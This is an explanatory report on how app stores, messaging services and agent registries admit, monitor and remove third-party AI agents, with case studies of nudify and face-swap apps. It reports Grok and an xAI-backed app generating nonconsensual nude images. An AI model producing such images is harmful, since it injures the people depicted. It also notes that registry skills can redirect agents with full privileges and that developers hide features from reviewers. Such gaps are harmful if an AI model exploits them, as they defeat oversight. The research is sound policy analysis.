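# Platform hosts as gatekeepers for third-party AI agents and bots

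## What does it mean for a platform to host someone else's AI agent?

Many AI agents reach the public through a company that did not build them. App stores, messaging services, AI assistants and public catalogues of add-ons distribute AI systems made by outside developers. They decide which systems to admit, how prominently to show them and when to remove them. A company or project in this position is a *host*. The system it carries is a *third-party agent*, whether it only makes conversation or also sends emails, runs code and spends money. Regulators are interested in hosts largely because there are few of them and many developers.

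Companion chatbots, which act as a friend or romantic partner, are a common example. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022. In one companion app, Tolan, people talk by voice to an animated character. Its maker, Portola, is a small firm with $10 million in seed funding, according to GeekWire, and it uses OpenAI's language model. According to OpenAI's *How Tolan builds voice-first AI with GPT‑5.1* (2026), each time the user speaks, Portola's software assembles a new prompt from a summary of recent messages, a description of the character, notes on tone, signals from the app and relevant memories, which are stored in a database run by a third company. OpenAI's model then generates the reply.

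Tolan involves four distinct parties. The *user* talks to the character, Portola is the *developer*, OpenAI is the *model provider*, and Apple, whose App Store distributes Tolan, is the host.

Now suppose a small firm also offers its companion as a messaging bot. A *bot* is an automated account controlled by a developer's software, and users only have to open a chat with it. RecoveryTeller, a research chatbot for people recovering from eating disorders, works this way. *Collective Voice* (2025) explains that users wrote to it on Telegram, GPT-4 generated the replies, and a database on the researchers' own server stored profiles and chat histories. Moving a companion from an app store to Telegram can change the host, and therefore what the host can observe and stop, without changing the developer or the model provider.

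Everyone in this chain can blame someone else. Rauh and colleagues read the terms of service of five popular companion apps and found clauses in all five implying that users alone are responsible for the chatbot's output and their own safety. They recommend that marketplaces such as app stores have some mechanism for protecting consumers from malpractice.

### Four kinds of hosting

How much a host could do about a bad companion depends mostly on where the software runs.

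| Kind of hosting | Where the software runs | What the host can see | What the host can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| App in a store | The user's phone and the developer's servers, usually with a model elsewhere | The submitted app, the developer's account, store payments and ratings; usually not the conversations | New downloads, updates and store payments; installed copies usually keep working |
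| Bot account on a messaging service | The developer's server | The account and any messages the service can read in transit; not the developer's prompts or database | The account and its chats; not the server behind it |
| Listing inside an AI assistant | The host's own systems, apart from any outside tools | The agent's instructions, its conversations and its calls to outside tools | The whole agent, or its connection to one tool |
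| Skill in a registry | The user's computer, or wherever the user's agent runs | The published files, the publisher's account and download counts; not the use people make of them | The listing and future downloads; not copies already in use |

The App Store listing for *AI Chat Girlfriend* illustrates what a store knows about an app it hosts. The listing names a company as the developer and shows a rating of 4.4 out of 5, and users can cancel their subscription through their App Store account. Its privacy section repeats what the developer "indicated". A store can examine the app that a developer submits, but a companion's personality is often stored on the developer's server, where the developer can later change it without submitting anything to the store.

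Telegram, a messaging service, describes bots as special accounts that need no phone number to set up. According to its *Bots FAQ*, a developer registers a bot through an account named BotFather and then connects it to the developer's own server. Telegram's intermediary server handles the encryption, so the company is able to see messages on their way to the bot, but it can't see what the developer does with them afterwards. If Telegram closes the account, the program remains on the developer's server and needs only a new account to connect to.

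A host can see much more of an agent that runs inside its own AI assistant. *LaQual* (2025) uses the name "LLM app stores" (after large language models) for services such as OpenAI's GPT Store, Coze and Poe, where developers configure, publish and host an agent in one place. A custom GPT is a packaged configuration of ChatGPT (*SoK*, 2026), so OpenAI is both its host and its model provider. If OpenAI removes the listing, no separate program keeps running elsewhere, although the developer can paste the same instructions into a rival service. The host sees less when an assistant calls outside software. The Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting models to tools and data, lets an agent send requests to a server run by a third party. The assistant's owner sees the request and the answer but has to trust the third party about what happens in between.

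A *registry* is a public catalogue where developers publish add-ons and users install them, often with little prior review. The typical add-on is a *skill*, a package of written instructions, and often code, that gives an existing agent a new ability. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) explains that the agent first reads a short description of the skill, then loads the full instructions when a task seems to need them. Those instructions can change what the agent does, so even a skill without code can cause harm. The best-known example in early 2026 was OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that users installed an OpenClaw skill with a single command, that it ran with all the agent's privileges on their system, and that publishing one required neither formal review nor a digital signature. The registry was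 therefore distributing the software with the widest access, even though it was the host least able to see what happened after installation. Anthropic moderated its own collection of skills, but it also had no formal mechanism to keep a running skill within what it had declared.

These categories leave out cloud platforms that run models for other firms, which are also hosts. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that duties to identify customers and keep records could in principle apply to the requests these platforms serve. The categories also leave out agents that log in to a shop or a bank with the user's own password. *Delegation Rights* (2026) distinguishes these agents from those a platform has listed. It accepts that a platform may have good reasons to restrict them, such as preventing fraud and limiting system load, but warns that a blanket ban may also protect the platform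 from a new competitor for its customers' attention.

### What a host can do

A host has powers over an agent from the developer's first registration until the developer's expulsion. It starts by checking the developer's identity, for which it can ask for company papers or settle for an email address. Next comes *pre-listing review*, which means any inspection the host makes before users can reach the agent, from an automatic scan to a person trying it. Permissions then limit what an admitted agent can access, such as the microphone, the contact list or the files on a computer. They are a useful second safeguard because a companion app that cannot open the contact list cannot copy it, even if its developer turns out to be dishonest.

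Through ranking, a host can make an agent hard to find without banning it, or show a bad one to people who were not looking for it. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* treats a registry's ranking and how it presents descriptions as part of an agent's security, because they influence which skills get installed. According to *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), newer skill marketplaces also decide which skills to admit using combined signals of usefulness and moderation, whereas earlier skill libraries used a single test score.

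Handling payments gives a host power over developers who want to earn money, and can also give it a share of their earnings. Algorithmia, an early marketplace for AI models, took a fee whenever a customer queried a model that someone else had uploaded (Gorwa and Veale, 2024, *Moderating model marketplaces*). A host paid this way loses income when it rejects a popular agent.

The host may be able to do *runtime monitoring*, which means observing what the agent does while people use it, but only where that activity passes through the host's systems. *Delisting* removes the agent from the catalogue or the service. An account ban removes the developer, usually along with everything else they published. The ban works only as long as the host can recognise the developer if they return, which is harder if the original identity check was weak.

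Hosts can also restrict a model without removing it. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from a notoriously hateful board of the forum 4chan, used it to post there more than 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Gorwa and Veale, Hugging Face's chief executive said three days after the model appeared that it could stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let visitors try it on the site or deploy it with one click. Staff later decided to block access completely. The company had no content policy for such a case at the time and was still working out its powers as it acted.

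### Gatekeepers

The idea that someone in the host's position should answer for other people's wrongdoing is older than the internet. *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) traces the word "gatekeeper" to Kurt Lewin, who in 1947 applied it to the wife or mother who decided which foods reached the dinner table. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman brought the term into liability theory by asking when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither committed nor chiefly profited from, but might have prevented. Accountants and lawyers with fraudulent clients were standard examples.

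Gatekeeping depends on the wrongdoer needing something that the gatekeeper can withhold. A fraudulent company needs an auditor's signature. The auditor can stop the fraud by refusing to sign, and the law can encourage refusal by penalising auditors who sign anyway. Similarly, a harmful companion app needs users, and an app store can deny it access to them.

Kraakman did not think this always worked. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions for compelling a gatekeeper to act. For hosts of AI agents they can serve as tests:

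1. The misconduct is serious, and penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it. The case for burdening hosts fails here if a regulator can readily find and fine the developers of harmful agents.
2. Hosts have too little reason of their own to act. If stores already keep harmful agents out to protect their reputations, a legal duty adds expense and not much else.
3. Hosts can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer could go. Harmful agents that pass review count against this. So does *displacement*, the movement of a removed agent, or its users, to another account, host or website.
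4. Legal rules can induce hosts to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost. A host that could find one bad companion only by reading millions of private conversations would struggle to meet this test.

Kraakman also counted the burden on innocent people. On a platform that hosts agents, these include honest developers whose apps wait in a review queue and users who lose an agent that did no harm.

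Reliability looks like the hardest test for agents, and Zittrain's account of file-sharing shows why. Newer peer-to-peer programs worked without any central website, so courts often had nothing left to shut down. Zittrain expected the pressure to move to software developers, who might have to write programs that they could recall or alter after installation. A registry has a similar problem once a skill has been copied to thousands of computers, whereas a custom GPT runs where its host can stop it.

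Kraakman also separated the jobs a gatekeeper might do. In Zittrain's summary, a whistleblower reports wrongdoing to the authorities, a bouncer turns away people who look bad by some simple measure, and a chaperone knows a client well enough to watch and influence what the client does. Reviewing agents before listing them is a bouncer's job. Monitoring them as they run is closer to chaperoning, but a chaperone such as an accountant has a limited number of clients and knows their business, while an AI company may host a vast number of small agents whose developers it has never spoken to.

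The theory has drawn several criticisms. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), an essay on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that gatekeeper liability makes sense only where combining it with direct liability deters corporate wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, and that the many conditions for this are hard to establish. The essay concerns corporate law, but the same burden of proof applies reasonably well to platforms. Laidlaw objects that Kraakman's definition treats the people subject to gatekeeping only as possible wrongdoers and pays little attention to their rights. *The New Gatekeepers* examines laws that require firms to inspect and discipline their business partners. It argues that these laws could help regulators who are short of resources, but warns that badly designed rules could give private companies broad, unsupervised authority.

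The European Union's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, uses "gatekeeper" in a different sense, to mean a very large platform that the European Commission has designated because businesses depend on it to reach their customers. Many of a gatekeeper's duties under the Act involve opening its platform to other companies. A National Law Review article written when the Act was still a proposal lists some of its duties, such as letting users uninstall pre-installed software and making it easier to install other companies' apps and app stores. A company can be a gatekeeper in both senses, and may then face pressure from one law to admit competitors and from another to keep out harmful agents.

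### Liability and notice

*Intermediary liability* is legal responsibility for what other people do or publish through one's service. A law can make a host liable for everything it carries, only for what it knew or should have known about, or for nothing. The United States, the European Union and China have set different rules. Zittrain cites the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani's argument that making online gatekeepers strictly liable would deter too much. In practice, hosts would block lawful material to be safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2012), an advocacy group, argued for broad protection of intermediaries because it leaves more room for expression and innovation. It held that users should be liable for their own unlawful acts online and that intermediaries generally should not.

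That division of blame depends on a user having posted something. But when a companion chatbot produces a message encouraging someone to self-harm, the user may not have asked for it, and the developer didn't write it. Gorwa and Veale identify a related difficulty with AI models, which can contain objectionable material and are also tools that people use for different purposes. A host can read all of an agent's instructions and still not know what it will later produce.

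*Notice and action* is a complaints procedure in which someone reports material as illegal and the host must assess the report and decide whether to remove the material, restrict it or leave it alone. Zittrain observes that taking things down after a complaint puts a service closer to the bouncer than to the chaperone, and that the bouncer's role is less onerous. But the procedure developed around material that stays the same, such as a defamatory post, which the host can read just as the person who complained did. A companion chatbot may produce a vile message for one user and never repeat it, and the app store that receives the complaint usually has no record of the conversation to check.

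## How do app stores check AI apps, and what gets through?

Apple and Google see little of what an AI app does once someone installs it, so much of their checking happens before they list it. In 2026 several groups tested how well this works on "nudify" apps, which both companies prohibit. These apps use AI to undress a person in a photograph or put the person's face on a naked body, usually without that person's knowledge. The testers found dozens of them in both stores.

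### From enrolment to removal

A developer first enrols with the store and accepts its contract. The stores differ in how much information about the developer they make public. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, took developers' legal addresses from Google Play listings, but Apple's store did not display even a developer's country. Enrolled developers can still be hard to reach. Investigators for the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* (2026) emailed the developers of the apps they named, and messages to two developers in Apple's store bounced. The project is the research arm of the nonprofit Campaign for Accountability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Offer 'Nudify' Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026).

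Next the developer submits the app. Automated scans look for malware and other obvious problems, and human reviewers try the app out. Generative AI makes the reviewers' job harder because an app's output depends on what someone asks it for. Aquino (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, reports that Google requires developers of such apps to give reviewers accounts that open every AI feature, including those that cost money or work only in certain countries. Google also advises developers to keep records of their own safety tests, such as evidence that the underlying model refuses to make explicit edits. It warns that reviews and appeals for these apps may take longer than usual.

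Reviewers check each app against the store's written rules. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) prohibit "overtly sexual or pornographic material" and anything "just plain creepy". The guidelines also require developers to disclose when they send personal information to another company's AI and to get the user's permission first, according to Cult of Mac's *New Apple rules keep apps from sending data to third-party AI*.

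Google Play's rules are more specific. They ban apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even if the developer labels the app a prank. A separate policy on AI-generated content also covers apps with an innocent purpose. As Daffalla and colleagues summarise it, an app that gives people access to generative AI must block users from generating anything the store restricts. In May 2026 the researchers found no equivalent policy at Apple.

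The developer also answers questions about the app's content, and the answers determine its age rating. According to *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, Apple's page of notices to developers, the questionnaire has covered dating features since 16 November 2026, including any virtual companion "that engages a user in sexual or romantic content". An app with such a companion gets a minimum rating of 18+, and developers must answer for every app by 12 January 2027. Google says an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings in its store. In both stores, a romantic companion app will get the right rating only if its developer answers truthfully.

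Stores keep checking apps after approving them. Google says it tests AI apps repeatedly because their features can be unpredictable. Users of either store can report an app, and Google gives some specialist organisations a priority reporting channel. A store that finds a violation can warn the developer, remove the app or close the developer's account, although honest developers sometimes lose their accounts too. Aquino adds that Google stops removed apps from earning money or advertising through its other services. Apple reports that in 2025 it kept out more than 150,000 apps with safety issues and terminated over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse, but these figures don't include violations it missed.

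### Clear rules, weak enforcement

A harmful app can reach users because the store's rules don't cover it, because the store doesn't enforce a rule that does, or because the app changes after the store approves it. Apps that turn up in a search for "nudify" are mostly an enforcement problem, since both stores already had rules against them.

The Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, published in January 2026, counted the nudify apps its investigators could find. The group's April report examined whether the stores' own search and advertising systems led people to more. Its October report, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026), was based on searches from accounts registered to a 13-year-old boy. All three tests used AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. The October removal figures below come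 from 商傳媒's *科技巨頭防線失守* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the test.

| | January 2026 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search terms | "Nudify", "undress" and similar, plus a list of apps from the broadcaster CNBC | Seven terms, including "deepfake" and "face swap" | Fourteen terms, including "AI photo editor" |
| Apps tested | Dozens of the top results | Top ten for each search: 49 apps on Google Play, 46 in Apple's store | First 15 for each search |
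| Apps counted as nudify apps | 55 on Google Play, 47 in Apple's store | 20 on Google Play, 18 in Apple's store | 135 across the two stores |
| Removed by Google | 31 | 7 | 6 |
| Removed by Apple | 28 by Apple's count, 27 by the project's | 15 | 25 |

In January, 38 of the apps were in both stores, so the 102 listings came from 64 different apps. One of the most popular was DreamFace, which produced a video of a test figure dancing topless in response to a typed request. Its terms of service prohibited sexually explicit content. Google rated it for ages 13 and up, and Apple for 9 and up.

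The stores' own ranking and advertising systems helped users find these apps. In April, the top result for three of the seven searches in Apple's store was an advertisement for a nudify app. Apple sells and places those advertisements itself. Two searches on Google Play brought up a row of sponsored apps, many of them openly pornographic. Apple's autocomplete suggestions led to nine nudify apps, and Google's led to two.

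Roughly 40% of the apps in the April searches were nudify apps by the Tech Transparency Project's definition. The searches were likely to turn up such apps, so the figure doesn't apply to AI apps in general. The definition is also broad, covering apps that put women in bikinis as well as those that made them naked. The project sometimes relied on the templates an app advertised because trying them cost money. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that the October total includes bikini and lingerie apps too. Some developers reject this standard. Kindroid, a companion app, let the investigators create a chatbot from a woman's photograph. The chatbot refused to send a topless selfie but sent one in a bikini, and the company replied that swimwear isn't sexual content "under any standard definition". The broader count has some basis,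 since Google's policy mentions people who are "minimally clothed", but it mixes clear violations with arguable ones.

By October both stores had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", but the investigators still found many such apps through other terms, such as "AI video generator". 商傳媒 reports that accounts with parental controls could still get 24 of the apps from Apple and 51 from Google. The controls filter apps by age rating, which depends on what developers tell the stores. One face-swap app was rated for ages four and up even though its icon showed a sex act.

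Apple and Google have both acted when others gave them lists of offending apps. In January Apple also warned developers whose apps it had not removed to fix violations or be removed from the store. A Google spokesman said in April that the company investigates violations when people report them. In October he said that it had suspended offending apps and restricted related searches. Apple declined to comment on the April findings, but said in October that it prohibits nudify apps and removes developers who add such features after review.

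This pressure had some effect. When the Tech Transparency Project retested DreamFace and two other apps from its January list, RemakeFace and Collart, none still produced nude images, though all three produced bikini ones. The makers of another app, AI Dress Up, released a stronger filter for Android on the day they replied to the investigators. So the stores and developers could fix much of the problem quickly once they knew about it. But they had nobody of their own doing the searches, which required only a phone, a new account and some fake photographs. In October, the apps that Apple and Google took down kept working on the test phones.

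### Apps with an innocent purpose

Face-swap apps are harder to write rules for because the same software that people use to put a friend's face on a film star can put a classmate's face on a naked body. Daffalla and colleagues, of Cornell and Georgetown universities, wanted to know how many of these apps had any protection against this kind of abuse.

The researchers searched both stores for "face swap" and collected 420 apps, of which they could test 155. Most of the others had no face-swap feature, worked only with pictures the developer supplied, had disappeared from the store or did not run properly. For each test, a researcher uploaded a clothed person's face and a picture of a nude body, both AI-generated, and asked the app to combine them. They used four pairs of pictures, showing men and women with light and dark skin, and did not try to trick the filters.

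All four swaps worked in 109 of the 155 apps, or 70%. Another 16 refused some swaps, and 30 refused all of them. Some apps displayed warnings against explicit material but still produced it.

In Apple's store, 80% of the apps allowed every swap, compared with 59% on Google Play. The researchers suggest that Google's policy on AI-generated content may explain the difference. That is plausible, but Google may also have removed bad apps faster. Between the original search and the tests, 27 listings disappeared from Google Play and 16 from Apple's store, although some may only have moved to a new address. Most of the Android apps tested still had no working filter, despite Google's rule requiring them to block this material, which is again a failure of enforcement.

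The study also helps to explain how these apps get through review. None of their store descriptions mentioned undressing anyone, so a reviewer would have had to try the feature. Trying it required payment in 56% of the unsafe apps, compared with 30% of the safe ones. Google requires full access for reviewers, which directly addresses this problem. A quick trial could still mislead, because half of the 16 partly safe apps failed only on pictures of people with dark skin. Reface, a partly safe app with more than 100 million Android installs, failed on the picture of a dark-skinned man. Its lawyer had told the Tech Transparency Project in April that Google had investigated Reface and found that it fully complied with Play policies.

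Some developers make their apps look harmless to get past store reviewers. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used to make deepfake nudes* reported that many developers advertise on pornographic websites and social media to people who want fake nudes, while keeping their store descriptions tame. According to Aquino, Google treats such advertising as a violation even if the app cannot do what the advertisement promises. Google can therefore act against an app without first finding that it produces such images, provided that someone notices the advertisement.

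Companion apps have a similar weakness. Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* reported almost 500 such apps in the stores. It also reported warnings from researchers at the University of Washington and Georgetown that many do too little to stop people from using a real person's likeness. A rule against apps whose purpose is to undress people does not obviously cover a companion app in which a user uploads a colleague's photograph and chooses "lover" as the personality.

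Apple tightened its rules on 16 October 2026, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment on the October findings. Rule 1.2 already required apps that host users' material to filter out objectionable content. According to Apple's notice, the rule now explicitly covers intimate images of people who have not consented, including AI-generated ones, and developers must prevent these images as well as remove them. Apple may remove an app if its developer lacks adequate safeguards or doesn't fix a violation after a warning. A face-swap app with an innocent description can therefore break the rules just by having no filter. Google already had a similar requirement, and the Android results suggest that the change won't make much difference unless Apple tests apps for compliance.

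The same update strengthened the penalty for apps that facilitate human trafficking or child exploitation. Apple will remove these apps from its own store and block them from the other stores and websites where some iPhone users can install apps.

### Apps that change after approval

On 2 November 2026, WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 apps and websites that hid tools for making sexual deepfakes. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, writes that investigators traced the network to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong. The apps looked harmless in review, offering features such as new hairstyles or pet portraits, but behaved differently for some users.

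The nonprofit AI Forensics did the underlying research. It identified 444 related app records, though these were not necessarily all in the stores at the same time, according to *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the findings. On 11 September 2026, 27 of the apps were still on Google Play and 21 were in Apple's store.

Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED gave it information about the network, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network hiding sexually abusive deepfake tools* (2026). 林 reports that Apple said the apps had complied with the rules when reviewed and that the developers changed the apps afterwards. Google had removed most of the network's apps from its store before WIRED contacted it, and did not comment.

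Apple had addressed this kind of deception in its October update. A new rule, 2.5.19, restates a long-standing ban on hidden features and applies it to developers who misrepresent an app during review and then change it. Apple calls this "bait-and-switch" and can remove the app and expel the developer from its developer programme.

These apps are hard to find because a reviewer who follows the rules carefully can open what looks like a pet-portrait tool and have no reason to reject it. Google retests apps after approval, which suits the problem better than a single inspection, but this will also fail if the tester sees only the harmless version. AI Forensics got further by looking for connections between apps and treating evidence against one as a reason to examine the others. Apple and Google could do the same, and they have information about developers' accounts and payments that outsiders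 lack.

### The stores' commission

Apple and Google take a cut of up to 30% when users buy subscriptions or credits inside an app, and they also earn money from ads in their stores. The Tech Transparency Project suggests that this income may be why they have been less than vigilant about nudify apps. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* discusses a demand that San Francisco has made to Apple based on the in-app payments.

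AppMagic, an analytics firm, estimated that the apps in the January report had earned $117 million over their lifetimes from 705 million downloads. This covers all sales, including those to people who wanted a cartoon portrait, and nobody knows what share came from abusive use. The October estimate was far higher, at $3.9 billion from 5.5 billion downloads, probably because searches such as "AI photo editor" returned some very popular general-purpose apps. The $3.9 billion is an estimate of what the apps made, although *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) presents it as Apple's and Google's own revenue.

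If users paid $117 million, a 30% commission would come to about $35 million, shared between two companies that each take in hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Neither company seems likely to risk its reputation by knowingly protecting these apps for that amount. Daffalla and colleagues found no link between an app's popularity and whether it had a working filter, so their data don't suggest that the stores treated popular apps more leniently or more strictly. The commission could still give the stores less reason to test AI apps thoroughly, because testing costs money and delays or excludes products that bring in revenue.

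### The pressure to remove Grok

Most of the apps in these tests came from little-known developers, but in January 2026 Apple and Google faced the same question about the app for Elon Musk's social network, X. Users were getting its chatbot, Grok, to undress women, and in some cases minors, in photographs. Daffalla and colleagues cite an estimate that this peaked at 6,700 images an hour. Three Democratic senators and a coalition of women's and advocacy groups called on Apple and Google to remove both the X app and the separate Grok app.

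Neither company did so. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in bikinis and other revealing clothes. According to AppleInsider's *Deepfake nonconsensual porn apps are advertising in the App Store*, Apple had threatened to remove Grok's developer, xAI. If so, the threat may have achieved more than delisting, because delisting would have left installed copies working. But regulators in Britain, the European Union and California were investigating at the same time, so it is hard to know which pressure led to the changes.

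When the Tech Transparency Project tested Grok's iPhone and Android apps for its April report, both blocked requests to undress people, and the project left Grok out of its count. It did count Uncensored AI, an app from a developer in Tokyo that sent users' requests to xAI and returned a topless picture of the test figure. The developer said he had "no idea" that Grok could produce such extreme content, and tightened the app's settings. The safeguards in xAI's own app did not protect people from another app that used xAI's technology, which is presumably why Aquino tells developers not to rely exclusively on a model's built-in filters.

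Campaigners still want Grok removed. On 3 December 2026, Sherman, of the women's rights group UltraViolet, called it a nudify app and complained that both stores continued to carry it. Apple and Google can remove Grok but can't disable only its image editor, and millions of people use a general chatbot for other things. Removing a small face-swap app is a much easier decision for the stores.

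## How do messaging apps admit and remove bots?

A messaging service never receives a bot's code, so it can't inspect the bot the way Apple or Google inspects an app. It can check who the developer is, limit which messages reach the bot and close the bot's account. Telegram, Discord and WhatsApp use these powers very differently. A small firm could put a companion chatbot on Telegram within minutes, but on WhatsApp it would need a business account and might still be barred.

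| | Telegram | Discord | WhatsApp's business interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must prove | Only that they have a Telegram account | The owner's identity, before the bot joins more than 100 communities | Control of a Meta business account; company documents for full access |
| What the bot can read | Everything people send it privately; in groups, usually only commands and replies to it | Commands, direct messages and mentions; other messages only with extra permission | Whatever customers send to the business |
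| What the host can read | Messages to and from the bot | Messages to and from the bot | Messages that pass through Meta's servers, and those that users report |
| What a ban can cover | The bot, its owner's account and related channels | The bot's access to data, or the whole bot | The whole organisation |

### Telegram

When a developer registers a Telegram bot, BotFather issues a token, a secret code that lets a program send and receive messages as that bot. *A Large-Scale Study of Telegram Bots* (Tsuchiya, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer can write the program in any language and run it on any computer. Telegram doesn't review the program first. One person can create up to 20 bots by default.

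Telegram relies on rules that it can enforce later. Its terms for bot developers prohibit malware, phishing, harassment, illegal goods and "media belonging to unconsenting third parties", which covers most sexual deepfakes. The terms hold developers responsible for whatever their bots produce. Telegram may moderate a bot but accepts no obligation to do so. It gives some bots a verified badge, which helps users tell official bots from imitations but isn't an endorsement.

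Telegram also has a financial interest in AI bots. According to its developer guide, *Bots*, a chatbot can hold several conversations with one user in parallel and display replies as the model generates them. While a developer has parallel conversations turned on, Telegram keeps 15% of what users spend in the bot. Users pay in Stars, Telegram's currency, which developers must use for digital goods to comply with Apple's and Google's app store rules. If a developer uses another payment system and ignores a warning, Telegram can hide the bot in the versions of its app distributed through those stores. Apple and Google therefore have some indirect power over Telegram bots.

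### Discord

On Discord, the people who run a community, called a server, can add bots to it. Before a bot can join more than 100 servers, the owner of its development team must verify their identity through Stripe, a payments company, according to Discord's *Getting Your App Verified*. Stripe asks for a photo of an identity document, and developers under 16 need a parent or guardian to help. This check links a widely installed bot to a real person, which Telegram's registration doesn't do, but it doesn't assess how the bot behaves.

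As a second check, Discord restricts bots' access to three kinds of information, which it calls *privileged intents*: who is online, who belongs to a server, and what people write. Discord's *Getting started with privileged intent review* explains that the review used to start at 100 servers, but since 10 June 2026 it has depended on how many people can see the bot. Developers can switch the access on themselves below 10,000 users, but above that they have 90 days to apply and must reapply every year. A bot without access to message content is still notified when someone posts a message, but the text field is empty.

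The new threshold is sensible, because a bot in 50 large servers can collect more conversations than one in 200 small ones. But Discord bases its decision on the developer's answers to a questionnaire, ideally with screenshots or a video, and lets the bot keep the requested access during the review. A dishonest developer could describe a harmless use and then do something else with the data.

The review also does little for people who use companion chatbots. Bots don't need special permission to read direct messages sent to them, so a companion that only talks one-to-one could reach a large audience without applying. Discord's rule mainly protects members of a community from a bot that collects what they say to each other.

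### WhatsApp

To run a bot through WhatsApp's official business interface, a developer needs a WhatsApp business account linked to a Meta Business Manager account and must accept a contract with WhatsApp. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, also verifies businesses. Alibaba Cloud, which helps companies use the service, lists the documents required, including registration documents and utility bills or bank statements. It describes verification as "essential for scale", so a business can apparently start using the service without it but can't expand that use very much.

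WhatsApp's business messaging policy, last updated on 23 September 2026, also lets a business contact only people who have agreed to be contacted. The business's opening message must follow a template that WhatsApp has approved. Once a user writes, the business can reply freely for 24 hours. A bot may write those replies, but the user must have a clear way to reach a person.

These rules would change how a companion chatbot works. Some companions send affectionate messages to users who have stopped talking to them. On WhatsApp, a bot could do this more than 24 hours after the user's last message only with an approved template, so WhatsApp could object to the practice. Telegram's terms prohibit spam and harassment, but developers don't have to submit messages for approval in advance. WhatsApp might not admit a romantic companion at all, because its policy bans dating services, adult services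 and sexually explicit messages. Digital Watch's *Meta changes WhatsApp terms to block third-party AI assistants* reported that WhatsApp also changed its terms in January 2026 to exclude general-purpose AI assistants from other companies.

Strict entry rules make things harder for harmless projects. Tsuchiya and colleagues found one Telegram bot that collected reports of pollution in Tbilisi and another that gathered information from volunteers in Greek refugee camps. A small group of volunteers running a bot may not have company papers, which Telegram doesn't require.

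### What the host can see

Discord and WhatsApp bots, like Telegram's, usually run on the developer's own server, where the platform can't see the model or its instructions. A developer could replace a cautious model with an unfiltered one without changing the bot's name, description or account. Telegram's terms require bots to behave "in a reasonably predictable manner" and to tell users about significant changes, but Telegram can enforce this only if it notices a difference in what the bot sends or someone reports it.

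A messaging service usually has access to more content than an app store does. A companion app sends conversations directly from the phone to the developer's server, while a bot's replies pass through the messaging service. When someone sends a photograph to a nudify bot on Telegram and receives a fake nude, Telegram carries both pictures. Telegram could also test suspicious bots with artificial photographs, as the Tech Transparency Project did with apps.

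Telegram says it automatically checks public images against a database of *hashes*, digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. This helps stop people from resharing those images. It works less well against a bot that makes new ones, because a new image has no hash in the database, and images in a private chat with a bot presumably don't count as public.

No form of encryption protects a user's messages from the developer of the bot they are talking to. *End-to-end encryption* means that only the sender and the recipient can read a message. When the recipient is a bot, the developer's program has to read the message, and can store it or pass it to a model provider.

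Encryption generally doesn't stop these hosts from reading messages exchanged with bots. Telegram can read ordinary bot chats, and Discord must be able to read messages in servers, since it removes their text before passing them to bots that lack permission to see it. WhatsApp encrypts personal chats end to end, but the sample code in Meta's *About the WhatsApp Business Platform* has the business send the text of its message to Meta's server in readable form. Meta can therefore technically read a business bot's messages, although the WhatsApp policy only describes reviewing business profiles, account information and messages that users report.

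### How bans work

Telegram can ban a bot at its sole discretion. It may also ban the owner's account and any related channels, delete chats and files, or attach a public "SCAM" label. If a bot sells digital goods, Telegram can withhold or take back the Stars the bot has earned, which gives it some power over paid bots even though it doesn't control their servers. Its terms forbid developers from getting around a ban by running a bot on someone else's token, but a person with a new phone number can open a new account and register another bot.

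WhatsApp usually escalates its penalties gradually. Vonage's *WhatsApp Business Platform policy enforcement*, a guide from a company that connects businesses to the service, describes a warning, then blocks of one or three days on certain activities, then blocks of five or seven days on all of them. After that, WhatsApp locks the account until the business appeals, and may eventually disable it permanently. Child exploitation and other severe violations can lead to immediate removal. WhatsApp also reduces how many messages a business can send if many people block or report it, so users' complaints can restrict a bot before anyone at WhatsApp has judged it. The most serious penalty bans the whole organisation from all future use. This should work better than banning one account, because new company documents cost more than a new username.

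Discord can withdraw a bot's access to data without removing the bot. This is useful when a bot has a legitimate purpose but collects too much. When Discord refuses a developer's application, it often gives the developer more time to correct it, and the bot may keep its access in the meantime. Discord's developer terms also allow it to cut off a bot completely, and the people who run a server can always remove a bot from it.

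### What 32,000 Telegram bots do

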